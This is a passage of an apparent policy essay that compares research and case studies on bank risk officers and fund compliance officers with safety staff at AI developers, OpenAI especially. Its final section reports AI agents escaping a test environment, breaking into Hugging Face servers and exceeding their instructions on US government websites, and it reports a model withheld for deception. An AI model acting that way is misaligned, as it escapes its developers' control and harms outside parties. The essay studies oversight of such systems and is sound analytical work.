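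The published version extends the data to 2018. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 statistical tests covering several measures of risk. Three per cent showed significantly lower risk after the mandate, 14 per cent showed significantly higher risk, and 83 per cent showed no significant change. The tests overlap heavily, so these percentages are not probabilities, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in more of the tests.

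Lawmakers' rules required the CRO to have relevant experience and to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The researchers could not tell from banks' filings whether this happened in practice, so they recorded only whether a bank had a CRO. They think some banks may have filled the post without giving it any power. Another possibility is that closer attention to risk led some banks to take less of it and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged. Banks did write more about risk, with the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's annual filing rising from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015.

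### Presence, status and reporting line

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what each one measured.

| Study | Feature of the officer | Outcome | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Presence, rank and relative pay, with board oversight | Share losses on the worst days | Lower where the index is higher | Cautious banks may choose stronger officers |
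| Keys and colleagues | Risk manager's share of top executives' pay | Mortgage defaults | Lower where the share is larger | Possibly a measure of the finance chief |
| Aebi and colleagues | Reporting line | Share returns in the crisis | Better with a line to the board, worse with a line to the chief executive | Rests on 13 banks |
| Pernell and colleagues | Presence | Holdings of new derivatives | Higher after an appointment | Banks planning to expand may appoint first |
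| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Presence, where the law required it | Volatility and other measures of risk | No consistent effect | Only four banks had to add a CRO |

The two studies that looked only at whether a bank had a chief risk officer found no benefit. The favourable results come from studies of the officer's status or reporting line. These findings are compatible, because an officer's real standing could matter even if merely having the position does not. Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their results as complementing Ellul and Yerramilli's for roughly this reason.

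The studies also define a chief risk officer (CRO) differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer, or even a chief compliance officer, as a CRO if the person's responsibilities covered the whole bank. On that definition, every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008, the worst year of the crisis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the officer's title. The same bank in the same year could therefore have a CRO under one definition but not the other.

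These differences do not fully explain the conflict. The 2010 version of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper associated stronger risk functions with less trading in derivatives, which is hard to reconcile with Pernell and her colleagues' findings. By 2012 that association no longer appeared in the crisis results. A finding that changes as researchers refine their method is a poor basis for policy, so on derivatives I would give more weight to the doubts than to either claim.

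Chief risk officers (CROs) also disagree about what their job is. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (2008), which examines CROs in the banking industry, describes some risk departments that wanted to be influential advisers on important business decisions and others that wanted to build measures of risk into how the bank judged its managers' performance. A study that treats all CROs as the same will average over people doing different work. Future research on AI safety officers will have the same problem if it records only which companies have one.

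None of this research isolates the effect of protection from dismissal. Rank, pay and a line to the board may go together with a secure job, but a CRO can be highly paid or see the directors every month and still be easy to fire. The bank studies therefore provide the least evidence on this protection, which sets the SEC's fund rule apart from most other compliance law.

### Compliance officers and fraud at investment advisers

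Investment advisers are a natural source of evidence on chief compliance officers (CCOs), because every adviser registered with the SEC must file a public form that names its CCO and gives the person's other titles. Researchers can match these forms with later cases of fraud. In principle, they could test whether fraud is more common at advisers whose CCO is also the finance chief or the owner.

Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, used what advisers reported on their disclosure forms about past violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring to estimate each firm's risk of fraud. An investor who avoided the 5 per cent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 per cent of the frauds and more than 40 per cent of the money lost. Fraud was thus almost eight times as likely at these firms as at the rest.

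Predicting fraud from disclosures is useful to investors and to SEC examiners choosing which firms to examine next. It does not show what a CCO contributes, because the prediction combines many disclosures and a factor can predict fraud without causing it. Small advisers, for example, often give the compliance post to someone with another job because they cannot afford a separate officer. If they also have more fraud, the reason could be the officer's divided loyalties, or it could be that nobody in the firm checks anyone else's work.

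Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) later found that the forms predict fraud by rogue employees better than firm-wide fraud, although they predict both to some extent. A rogue employee is the easier case for a compliance officer, because executives usually want to catch a trader who is stealing from clients. The officer most needs independence when the executives are themselves involved, and the firm's disclosures are less useful to outsiders for predicting that kind of fraud.

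Commercial research makes bolder claims on weaker evidence. Convergence (2020), a data vendor, examined advisers that the SEC had taken action against and reports that certain of what it calls high-risk business conditions existed in 67 per cent of the cases. In a paper about the strains on CCOs, it advises investors to avoid one of these conditions. The percentage means little without the equivalent figure for advisers that the SEC had not acted against. For example, a CCO with a second job would be a serious warning if only 30 per cent of honest advisers had such a CCO, but would not indicate fraud if 67 per cent did.

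### Auditors who softened their reports to the board

The best-known experiment on reporting lines produced a result unfavorable to board access. Governance codes commonly recommend that internal auditors report to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, because reporting to management might tempt them to hold back. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) tested this on 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a company, some for a report to the audit committee and others for a report to management. The experiment also varied how high the risk was.

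Reporting to the audit committee should have freed auditors to speak, but it made them more guarded when the risk was high. They felt more personally threatened than auditors reporting to management and gave lower assessments of the risk.

The result makes sense given the auditor's position. A manager who is warned privately can fix the problem, but an auditor who warns the directors accuses management in front of its own supervisors. The auditor then goes back to work among the accused managers, who still influence the auditor's budget, promotion and daily life. This interpretation goes a little beyond what the experiment measured, but it implies that board access without protection against retaliation could produce milder reports than no board access at all.

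The participants had real experience, but no history with the managers in the story and no job at stake. An officer who has met privately with the same directors every quarter for years may feel quite differently from one writing to an imaginary committee. The study also leaves open whether a rule like the SEC's, which gives directors control over the officer's pay and removal, would have removed the threat. An experiment to test this would be easy to run and valuable.

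Norman and her colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, having auditors break a fraud assessment into separate parts before reaching an overall judgement. The technique affects external auditors in ways that companies might welcome, but they found that it did not have the same effects on internal auditors or bring the expected benefits, so the pressure on internal auditors still had to be dealt with.

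The experiment and the bank data seem to conflict, since Aebi and colleagues found that banks did better when the CRO reported to the board. Both findings could be true. A board that chose to supervise its CRO directly has probably made clear that it wants to hear bad news, whereas a participant in an experiment has no reason to assume so. One experiment and data from thirteen banks are too little evidence to settle the question.

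### What officers and AI experts say

Surveys can reveal events that never appear in public filings, such as a request to rewrite a report. In a survey published in 2015 by the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, more than half of nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America said that someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Internal auditors have more formal independence than most compliance staff, so this suggests that a right to report to directors does not end pressure to change findings.

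The survey of auditors does not show how often they gave in to pressure, because those who refused and those who gave in would both have answered yes. A yes may also reflect a single incident in a long career, so it does not show that interference is constant. People who have had a bad experience may be more likely to respond, and a professional body has an interest in showing that its members need stronger protection. The same caution applies to the compliance society's survey, in which nearly three-quarters of respondents were worried about personal liability. Neither survey compares officers who have removal protection with those who do not, which would be the most useful comparison.

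The most relevant survey on AI asked experts what developers should do. GovAI sent it in 2023 to 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 (55 per cent) replied. They rated 50 proposed practices for companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities. Several came straight from corporate risk management: appointing a chief risk officer, setting up a board risk committee, and having an internal audit team that reports to the directors. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50, and 98 per cent agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it.

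Agreement on this scale helps anyone drafting a law or a company policy, because it suggests that specialists broadly accept the basic ideas. But GovAI chose whom to ask, many respondents already worked on AI risk, and they gave up nothing by agreeing that a company should have a CRO. They did not have to say whether the officer should be able to overrule the chief executive, or what the company should give up to make that possible. Few can have seen such an officer at work in an AI company, because there had been hardly any. The survey is evidence of expert opinion, but it did not test whether these officers make models safer.

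### From bank risk to broken rules and dangerous models

The bank studies concern a different kind of failure from the one a compliance officer tries to prevent. Banks exist to take risks, and a good CRO may sometimes advise taking more, but a bank may not engage in bribery even when it is profitable. The usual measures would also miss many breaches. The late trading and market timing that led to the SEC's fund rule earned steady fees for the advisers involved, and would have made their businesses look healthy until they were investigated. A fall in the volatility of a company's shares could mean that its compliance officer had prevented a fraud, or that a fraud had taken place and nobody had found it yet.

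AI safety officers, like chief risk officers (CROs), deal mostly with lawful risks, but share prices are the wrong measure of their work because they reflect what investors expect to gain or lose and leave out harm to everyone else. If a developer's shares became less volatile after it appointed a new safety officer, the change would be much more likely to reflect customers, competitors or interest rates than a lower risk from biological weapons.

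The crisis also helped bank researchers by testing every bank within about 18 months and exposing those whose risk controls had been for show. Without it, the banks that took the largest risks would have looked like the most successful. No comparable event has separated careful AI developers from careless ones, and nobody should want one. A developer's good record so far may therefore reflect good judgement or luck.

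Too few companies also build the most capable AI models for any statistical method to isolate the effect of a reporting line. There are only five or six, and they differ in ownership, products and culture as well as in how they treat safety staff. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 banks over 16 years and still could not fully separate the officer's influence from the bank's character.

Researchers could learn more from records of release decisions than from waiting for disasters. For each release, a developer could record what the safety officer recommended, whether executives changed their plans, how long the tests took and whether anybody shortened them. One company might produce dozens of these records in a few years. If it gave its officer protection from removal halfway through, outsiders could see whether objections became more frequent and whether executives accepted more of them. They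 would need access to the records, and the company's reasons for making the change might also affect the results. But this would be a much more direct test than anything in the banking literature.

Pernell and her colleagues' explanations may apply to AI better than any of the numbers do. A safety framework sets thresholds, and an officer could come to see the job as getting each model released just below them, much as some CROs used up their banks' margins of safety. Engineers who know that a safety officer will review a model may feel less need to raise their own doubts about it. Whether or not its officer is hard to dismiss, an AI developer could guard against the first tendency by asking the officer to report how close each model came to a threshold, and against the second by keeping engineers responsible for the dangers they notice.

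## What inquiries into corporate failures found

Official inquiries can show how executives responded to a particular warning, which the bank statistics leave out. In one of the broadest inquiries, in March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, a body of bank and securities regulators from five countries, compared large financial firms that had done well in the first months of the mortgage crisis with those that had done badly.

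Managers at the more successful firms had shared information across the whole company sooner. Some had spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge what they held. At the less successful firms, layers of management tended to delay or distort bad news on its way up. The supervisors did not name the firms, and they judged them on only the first few months of the crisis. Lehman Brothers, which had just reported a record annual profit, went bankrupt six months later.

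### Lehman Brothers: limits that executives could move

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) presents the findings of his investigation into Lehman's collapse for the bankruptcy court, for which his team reviewed about 34 million pages. Lehman's risk department appeared strong. It had around 450 staff by 2008, and others in the industry thought it among the best. Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer from 2004. Every day the firm compared its risks with an overall limit on how much it was prepared to lose in a year. Valukas later testified to Congress that Lehman had told the SEC in writing that it could not exceed this limit "under any circumstances".

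From 2006, Lehman's executives put much more of the firm's own money into commercial property and loans for company buyouts. Antoncic opposed many of the deals and the overall size of the loan business. When she told colleagues the total was getting too large, the head of the loan review committee replied that he liked all the deals under consideration. She answered that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. Risk officers often face this problem, because each deal can look reasonable by itself and nobody proposing one is responsible for the total.

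The executives went ahead, and by July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 loans that broke its limit on the loss it would risk in a single deal, some by a factor of six. It eventually exceeded its limit for commercial property by 70 per cent and its limit for buyout loans by 100 per cent. It also left its property investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn.

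Executives raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $4 billion in three steps. They approved the last increase on 14 January 2008 and backdated it to 3 December, so that on paper the firm had not exceeded the limit since then. They had also changed how the limit was calculated. Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the previous year's assumptions would have produced a limit of about $2.5 billion.

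How much the directors knew is less clear. They approved the growth strategy, and management discussed the firm-wide figures at every meeting of the board's risk committee. But officers did not fully tell them how large the overruns were or how long they lasted. Before a board presentation on risky mortgages in March 2007, one executive wrote that Lehman's president wanted an optimistic tone and not too much detail. The directors generally did not know, or could not recall, that the calculation behind the 2008 limit had changed. Two said they would have wanted to know.

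Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman had removed Antoncic in 2007 for opposing its risky investments. Valukas cites these reports but makes no finding that they were right. The former chief financial officer later took over as CRO. According to the same reports, Lehman also removed Michael Gelband, who ran the division that would hold many of the loans and had objected to several of them. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, thought Gelband was really objecting to how the profits were split, since the investment bankers received half the income from the loans and bore none of the risk. Fuld discounted Gelband's objection even though Gelband ran a large business, which most risk officers do not.

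Outside supervision did not make up for this either. The SEC received regular reports on Lehman's risks and limits, but its staff did not think it was their job to question management's business judgement. Several senior posts in Lehman's risk department were also vacant. Valukas records that nobody headed market risk throughout 2007 and 2008, or credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007.

Valukas concluded that nobody had a "colorable" claim (one plausible enough to take to court) against Lehman's officers or directors over risk management. Delaware law protects business decisions unless they are grossly negligent, and Lehman's risk limits were internal rules that executives were legally free to break. He was deciding whether anyone could sue, so his conclusion does not imply that he approved of how Lehman treated its risk officers.

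### MF Global: the same post before and after a dismissal

MF Global, a commodities broker, replaced its chief risk officer in the middle of a dispute, which allows a comparison of two officers who faced the same trade. The broker created the post after an employee's unauthorised trading lost the firm $141 million overnight in 2008. Michael Roseman, who took the job that August, ran the risk department worldwide and reported regularly to the board. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, Roseman (2012) says he answered to the chief executive. The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) describes him as reporting directly to the board. This discrepancy suggests that the reporting line was never very clear.

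Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive and chairman of MF Global in March 2010. He wanted to make quick profits from the bonds of financially troubled European governments. The firm bought the bonds and used them as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. Accounting rules let it record the profit at once and take the bonds off its balance sheet. But it still bore the loss if a government defaulted, and it had to find more cash if the bonds fell in price or lenders began to doubt that it could repay them.

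Roseman worried first about default and then, as the position grew, about the cash. The directors voted on each large increase.

| Date | Limit on the bonds | Position of the CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1 billion | Roseman urges caution and agrees the limit with Corzine |
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman questions further growth, and the two take it to the board |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman shows the board how lenders could all demand cash at once |
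| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | His successor, Michael Stockman, supports the increase |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supports it if the finance chief confirms there is enough cash |
| August 2011 | Capped, to shrink as bonds mature | Stockman opposes any increase and recommends hedging |

In September 2010, the month Roseman first took his doubts to the board, Corzine hired a search firm to find a new chief risk officer. In November he told Roseman to report to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, who had been Corzine's chief of staff when Corzine was governor of New Jersey. Corzine dismissed Roseman in January. Roseman testified that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" in the dismissal, according to NJ 101.5.

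The congressional staff concluded that the new reporting line had sidelined Roseman and deprived the board of an independent assessment. This is probably true of the months that followed, but it understates the directors' responsibility for their decision in November. By his own account, Roseman showed them detailed scenarios that month, and some of them called the scenarios implausible. They raised the limit anyway, on condition that they would review it early in 2011, by which time Roseman had left.

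A rule like the SEC's, requiring directors to approve the dismissal, might not have saved him. Corzine chaired the board, which had just sided with him on the substance. In June 2011 the directors met without management. Corzine remarked outside the room that they should find someone else if they did not think he was the right person, and they approved the increase in limits. One director, Martin Glynn, had already told Stockman that he expected "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits because earnings were weak elsewhere. The directors knew the facts and had met privately, but they were unwilling to lose their chief executive over the trade.

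A congressman suggested that MF Global had replaced Roseman with a yes-man in Stockman, who did describe the trade to the board in March 2011 as a unique opportunity. By July, however, Stockman was warning that Europe could get worse and asking for a plan to reduce the position. Replacing Roseman thus gave Corzine about six months of agreement, during which the limit nearly doubled. Stockman (2012) testified that the CRO had no formal responsibility for managing the company's cash, although his staff analysed how much it might need. A shortage of cash brought the company down, and it filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011 with customers' accounts $1.6 billion short.

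### HBOS: a dismissal that two sides explain differently

Paul Moore's case is among the best known in British banking, but the evidence about it conflicts. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks, from 2002 to 2005. In a memorandum to a parliamentary committee, *Paul Moore's memo in full*, Moore (2009) writes that he was formally responsible for overseeing whether executives complied with the rules of the regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA had approved him personally for the compliance role. He reported to the chief financial officer, one of the executives he was supposed to oversee.

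Moore says he warned the bank's leaders that it was taking excessive risks. Fraser reports that Moore maintains James Crosby, the chief executive, personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore had presented his research to the board and its audit committee. If so, his access to the directors did not protect him.

HBOS asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG found that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Crosby later told a parliamentary commission on banking standards that the investigation was completely independent and that the bank had not removed Moore for raising challenges. The former chairman, Lord Stevenson, gave similar evidence, according to The Herald, and the next day a member of the commission called him "either dishonest or delusional".

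Moore's first reply, made to the Sunday Herald, is that KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it was investigating a complaint against a client that paid it every year. This is a fair reason to give the finding less weight, but it does not show that the finding was wrong. His second reply is that the regulator required his post, so the bank could not have made it redundant. This casts doubt on the bank's explanation but does not establish the motive, because a bank can keep a required post but want someone else in it.

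The regulator's findings are stronger evidence about the job itself. In December 2004, after an outside review and some improvements, the FSA found that HBOS's risk department still lacked the influence it needed over the business. Whatever the reason for Moore's departure, his successor took over part of a function that the regulator already knew was weak.

By 1 October 2008 HBOS was running out of cash and had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), by the FSA's two successors, the FCA and PRA, traces the lack of cash largely to doubts about whether the bank was solvent. It holds the board ultimately responsible, as Littleton Chambers (2020) notes. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned in February 2009 when Moore's memorandum became public. Moore's department checked compliance with the regulator's rules and could not by itself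 have stopped the bad lending and unstable funding that ruined the bank, so HBOS might still have failed if he had stayed.

### Wells Fargo: risk officers inside the division they checked

For years, employees at Wells Fargo branches met their sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had a chief risk officer with a central staff, and each division also had its own risk officers. The risk officer in the division that ran the branches worked under Carrie Tolstedt, the division's head, so the central staff depended on the division for much of what they knew.

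Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), based on 100 interviews conducted by four independent directors and a law firm, found that Tolstedt disliked challenge and negative information. She and her division's risk officer failed to pass problems on and "also worked to impede such escalation", as quoted in 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation*. The risk officer was close to the business, as the SEC wanted fund compliance officers to be, but no board controlled the appointment. That closeness then helped the division resist oversight.

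The directors had much less information than they needed. Financial Advisor reported that they believed after one briefing that the bank had fired between 200 and 300 people for sales abuses, mostly in southern California. The true number, which became public when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, was about 5,300. The investigators criticised the board for not asking for more detailed reports, not centralising the risk staff sooner, and not insisting that the chief executive dismiss Tolstedt earlier. They deserve credit for criticising their own colleagues, but a board that investigates itself has an obvious interest in finding that management misled it.

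Republican and Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee later examined the clean-up. The Republican staff concluded that the bank had not adopted even the most common risk management practices. In House Financial Services Committee (2020), the Democratic staff accused the bank's CRO of wanting to limit compensation to customers and manipulate regulators. They also described a policy, in force until 2017, that let the bank misuse legal privilege to hide documents from its regulators and its own board. If the accusation against the CRO is fair, protecting that officer from dismissal would not have helped customers.

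The bank took back or cancelled $75 million of pay from Tolstedt and the former chief executive. It also abolished the sales targets. That may have helped more than any change to the risk department, because branch staff no longer had the same reason to cheat.

### Silicon Valley Bank: eight months without an officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in March 2023 after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. It had put their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months, from April 2022 until around the end of the year, while rates were rising fast.

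The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank describes a problem that began before the chief risk officer's post fell vacant. The bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it did have a chief risk officer. In 2022 its managers responded to a breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the bank's measured risk, although its bond holdings had not changed. The review also found that the directors did not receive adequate information from management and did not hold management to account.

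Directors who leave the chief risk officer's post empty for eight months in a dangerous market probably do not expect its holder to affect many decisions. A bank that lost its finance chief would normally name an acting one within days.

The changed assumption about deposits had much the same effect as Lehman's new way of calculating its limit. An AI developer could achieve a similar effect by redesigning a safety test. An officer with the right to stop releases above a threshold has little power if someone else decides how to measure those releases.

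### Two compliance officers and the SEC

In 2015 the SEC brought two cases within about two months of each other that depended on the chief compliance officer's position. It charged the officer in one and the officer's boss in the other.

Pekin Singer Strauss was a small investment adviser in Chicago. Its CCO had little compliance experience and several other duties, and he estimated that he could spend only 10 to 20 per cent of his time on compliance. He told the firm's president that he needed help but did not get enough. The firm then failed to carry out its required annual compliance reviews on time in 2009 and 2010. The SEC charged the firm and its president but not the CCO.

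Compliance officers can cite the case when they ask for staff, because an executive who refuses them can become personally liable for what goes wrong. The case also shows how weak the adviser rule is in practice. Pekin Singer had a CCO, as the law required, but the appointment achieved very little for at least two years. The SEC's order came about five years after the missed reviews.

BlackRock Advisors, whose CCO the SEC charged over weak policies on outside activities, also failed to give fund directors information they needed. A portfolio manager's private energy business had formed a joint venture with a coal company, whose shares became the largest holding in one of the funds he managed. BlackRock knew of the business and let him continue, but did not tell the funds' directors about the conflict of interest. The SEC found that the firm and its CCO also caused the funds to fail to report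 to their boards that the manager had broken BlackRock's policy on private investments.

Those boards had all the powers of Rule 38a-1, including the sole right to remove a fund's CCO. They could not use those powers on this matter because nobody told them there was anything to decide. The rule failed at the point its critics would expect, when the adviser's own staff decided what was worth reporting.

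### What was missing, case by case

These seven cases differ in whether the officer could reach the directors, whether the officer was safe from dismissal, whether the people who needed the facts had them, and whether the directors were willing to act.

| Case | Access | Protection | Information | Willing board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Unclear | Disputed | Missing: directors lacked details of the overruns | Unclear |
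| MF Global | Reduced from November 2010 | Missing | Present | Missing until August 2011 |
| HBOS | Present, by Moore's account | Disputed | Present, by Moore's account | Missing |
| Wells Fargo | No clear gap | Not tested | Missing: the division held it back | Missing |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Nobody in the post | Nobody in the post | Missing: directors lacked adequate reports | Missing |
| Pekin Singer | Not at issue | Not at issue | Missing: reviews came late | Not at issue; the president decided |
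| BlackRock | Present in law | Present in law | Missing: fund boards did not hear | Not tested |

Information was missing in five of the seven cases, and a willing board was missing in four. Protection was clearly missing only at MF Global, though two other cases are disputed. Setting aside Silicon Valley Bank, where the post was empty, access was clearly a problem only at MF Global, and only after Corzine changed the reporting line.

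The count is weak evidence because it covers only seven cases, several entries are judgements that another reader might change, and the categories affect one another. Directors may lack information because an officer fears dismissal, and inquiries will seldom find evidence of a warning that nobody gave. Protection from dismissal may therefore matter more than the table suggests. Still, the two rights that are easiest to write into a policy, a reporting line to the board and a rule on removal, would not have been enough in most of these cases.

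Hindsight may also make the officers look better than they did at the time. Roseman's scenario, in which all the lenders demanded cash together, now seems prescient, but directors in 2010 had to weigh it against a profitable trade, a European rescue fund and a chief executive with a famous record. Investigators also search a failed company's emails for warnings, which they would find at any large bank, but nobody counts the risk officers at healthy banks who gave similar warnings and were wrong.

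### Objections that worked

A few successful objections have come to light because something else went wrong, including a small one at MF Global. In the summer of 2010, business units asked for higher limits on European bonds. Roseman and Corzine disagreed about the danger but settled on a total of $1 billion, with shorter maturities to reduce the risk. Roseman thought the company could still fund or sell that amount of bonds if conditions changed. The compromise lasted only a month or two. In August 2011, Stockman also succeeded only in part. The board capped the position but thought his hedges were too expensive, and by then the bonds were worth about four and a half times the company's equity. Executives give up the least by accepting an objection when the position is small, but that is also when the officer has the least evidence for it.

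A risk officer succeeded more clearly in JPMorgan's dealings with Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. In 2007 a trading desk wanted to take on more than $1 billion of exposure to funds that invested with him. The investment bank's chief risk officer was among those who resisted, according to facts the bank accepted in a January 2014 settlement with federal prosecutors. Madoff would not let the bank examine his business directly, and the bank held the exposure to about $250 million. The risk officer needed no proof of fraud because the burden lay with the traders who wanted to invest, and nobody could check the investment.

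Goldman Sachs changed course even earlier, in December 2006. After its mortgage desk had lost money for ten days in a row, its finance chief, David Viniar, called a meeting at which the firm decided to reduce its mortgage exposure. Congressional investigators later reconstructed these events from internal emails. Viniar had daily figures he trusted, the seniority to call the meeting and colleagues who wanted to hear what he had found. The Senior Supervisors Group found similar conditions at the firms that did well. Viniar was not a compliance officer and had no special protection.

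In both of these cases, executives listened to an officer who was protecting the firm's own money. JPMorgan limited its exposure and later withdrew most of what it had invested, but it did not report its suspicions to the American authorities, and it paid $1.7 billion for failures that had let Madoff's customers go on losing money. Goldman reduced its risk partly by selling mortgage investments to clients, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled buyers of one of them. None of these inquiries records an officer who stopped a profitable deal solely because it would harm other people.

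## What has happened when AI safety staff and executives disagreed

No regulator or bankruptcy examiner has yet published an account of a dispute inside an AI developer based on the company's own emails. The public record consists of company statements, accounts by named people, and press reports that rely on anonymous staff. Company statements are good evidence of what a company did but weak evidence of why. Former employees who give their names risk their reputations if they lie, but they usually know only part of the story and may have left in anger. Anonymous staff can reveal what nobody will say openly, but readers cannot judge their motives.

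### OpenAI before the summer of 2026

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Three directors who had focused on AI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

Nobody disputes these events, but people disagree about why they happened. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. No designated safety officer is known to have taken part, and OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework only a month after these events.

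The episode shows a risk in any plan that relies on directors to protect a safety officer. Unlike MF Global's directors, OpenAI's were willing to lose their chief executive, and they had the legal power to remove him. They could not make the removal last because the employees and the largest investor wanted him back.

Two news reports describe AI companies bypassing or rushing internal safety review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. In July 2024 anonymous employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date it had already chosen. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff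 but denied cutting corners. The GPT-4o reviewers may have had full authority to object, but a week gave them little time to find problems.

Some staff who raised concerns also lost their jobs. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, mainly for leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo about its security that he had written and shared with directors. If so, he lost his job partly because he shared his concerns with the board, an outcome the internal auditors in the experiment by Norman and colleagues seem to have feared.

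In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, as with Paul Moore's departure from HBOS.

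Other people left by choice. Miles Brundage, who led a team that worked on preparing for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024 and complained of growing limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AI's risks. Neither described a specific release he had tried to stop.

### The head of preparedness

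OpenAI's nearest equivalent to an RSO has been the head of preparedness, whose team tests models for catastrophic risks. Aleksander Madry, the first to hold the post, moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who followed him, stepped back in spring 2025, and OpenAI was still advertising for a successor that December. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and he ran the team for about five months.

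The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team but does not dispute that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. It says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

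There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that specialists inside the engineering teams are closer to the models. The SEC made a similar argument for letting fund advisers employ compliance officers, but Wells Fargo's divisional risk officer showed the danger of being so close to the business. OpenAI's specialists at least report to a head of safety. But Jain, who took over as interim head in July, reported to Mia Glaese, a vice-president who also led alignment research, according to a Wired report cited by Gizmodo. The reporting line therefore ran through the company's research side, whose models Jain's staff assess.

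The turnover extends beyond one post. Gizmodo reports that Jan Leike, who led research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024, followed by Brundage and then, in July 2026, by Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also broke up a seven-person team that promoted its mission of benefiting humanity. Mark Chen, the research chief, told Wired that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. That could explain the reorganisations without any dispute, and Gizmodo says it has no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster.

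Still, short tenures weaken an officer even if nobody forced the predecessors out. Someone five months into a job has had little time to learn which executives leave things out of their reports, and the executives can expect to outlast any officer who objects.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI temporarily halted development of new models. In early August, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what it called a critical threshold. On 25 September, it said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and hours later it paused training again. The company expects that it will have to "hit pause"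 again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Three days later OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done badly on tests of whether it followed its developers' intentions, and was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

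OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest public case of safety staff affecting a release, and it did the company some harm. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) responds to the theory that such announcements are meant to excite investors, and argues that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

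But it does not show an officer overruling a chief executive, because there is no evidence that Altman wanted to go ahead. He had been calling publicly for the industry to slow down. OpenAI has not made clear whether he, Jain or the foundation's safety committee made the decision. The conditions for an objection were also unusually good. The company had just had two embarrassing incidents, AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and OpenAI could keep using the same base model for later versions. By early December, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available.

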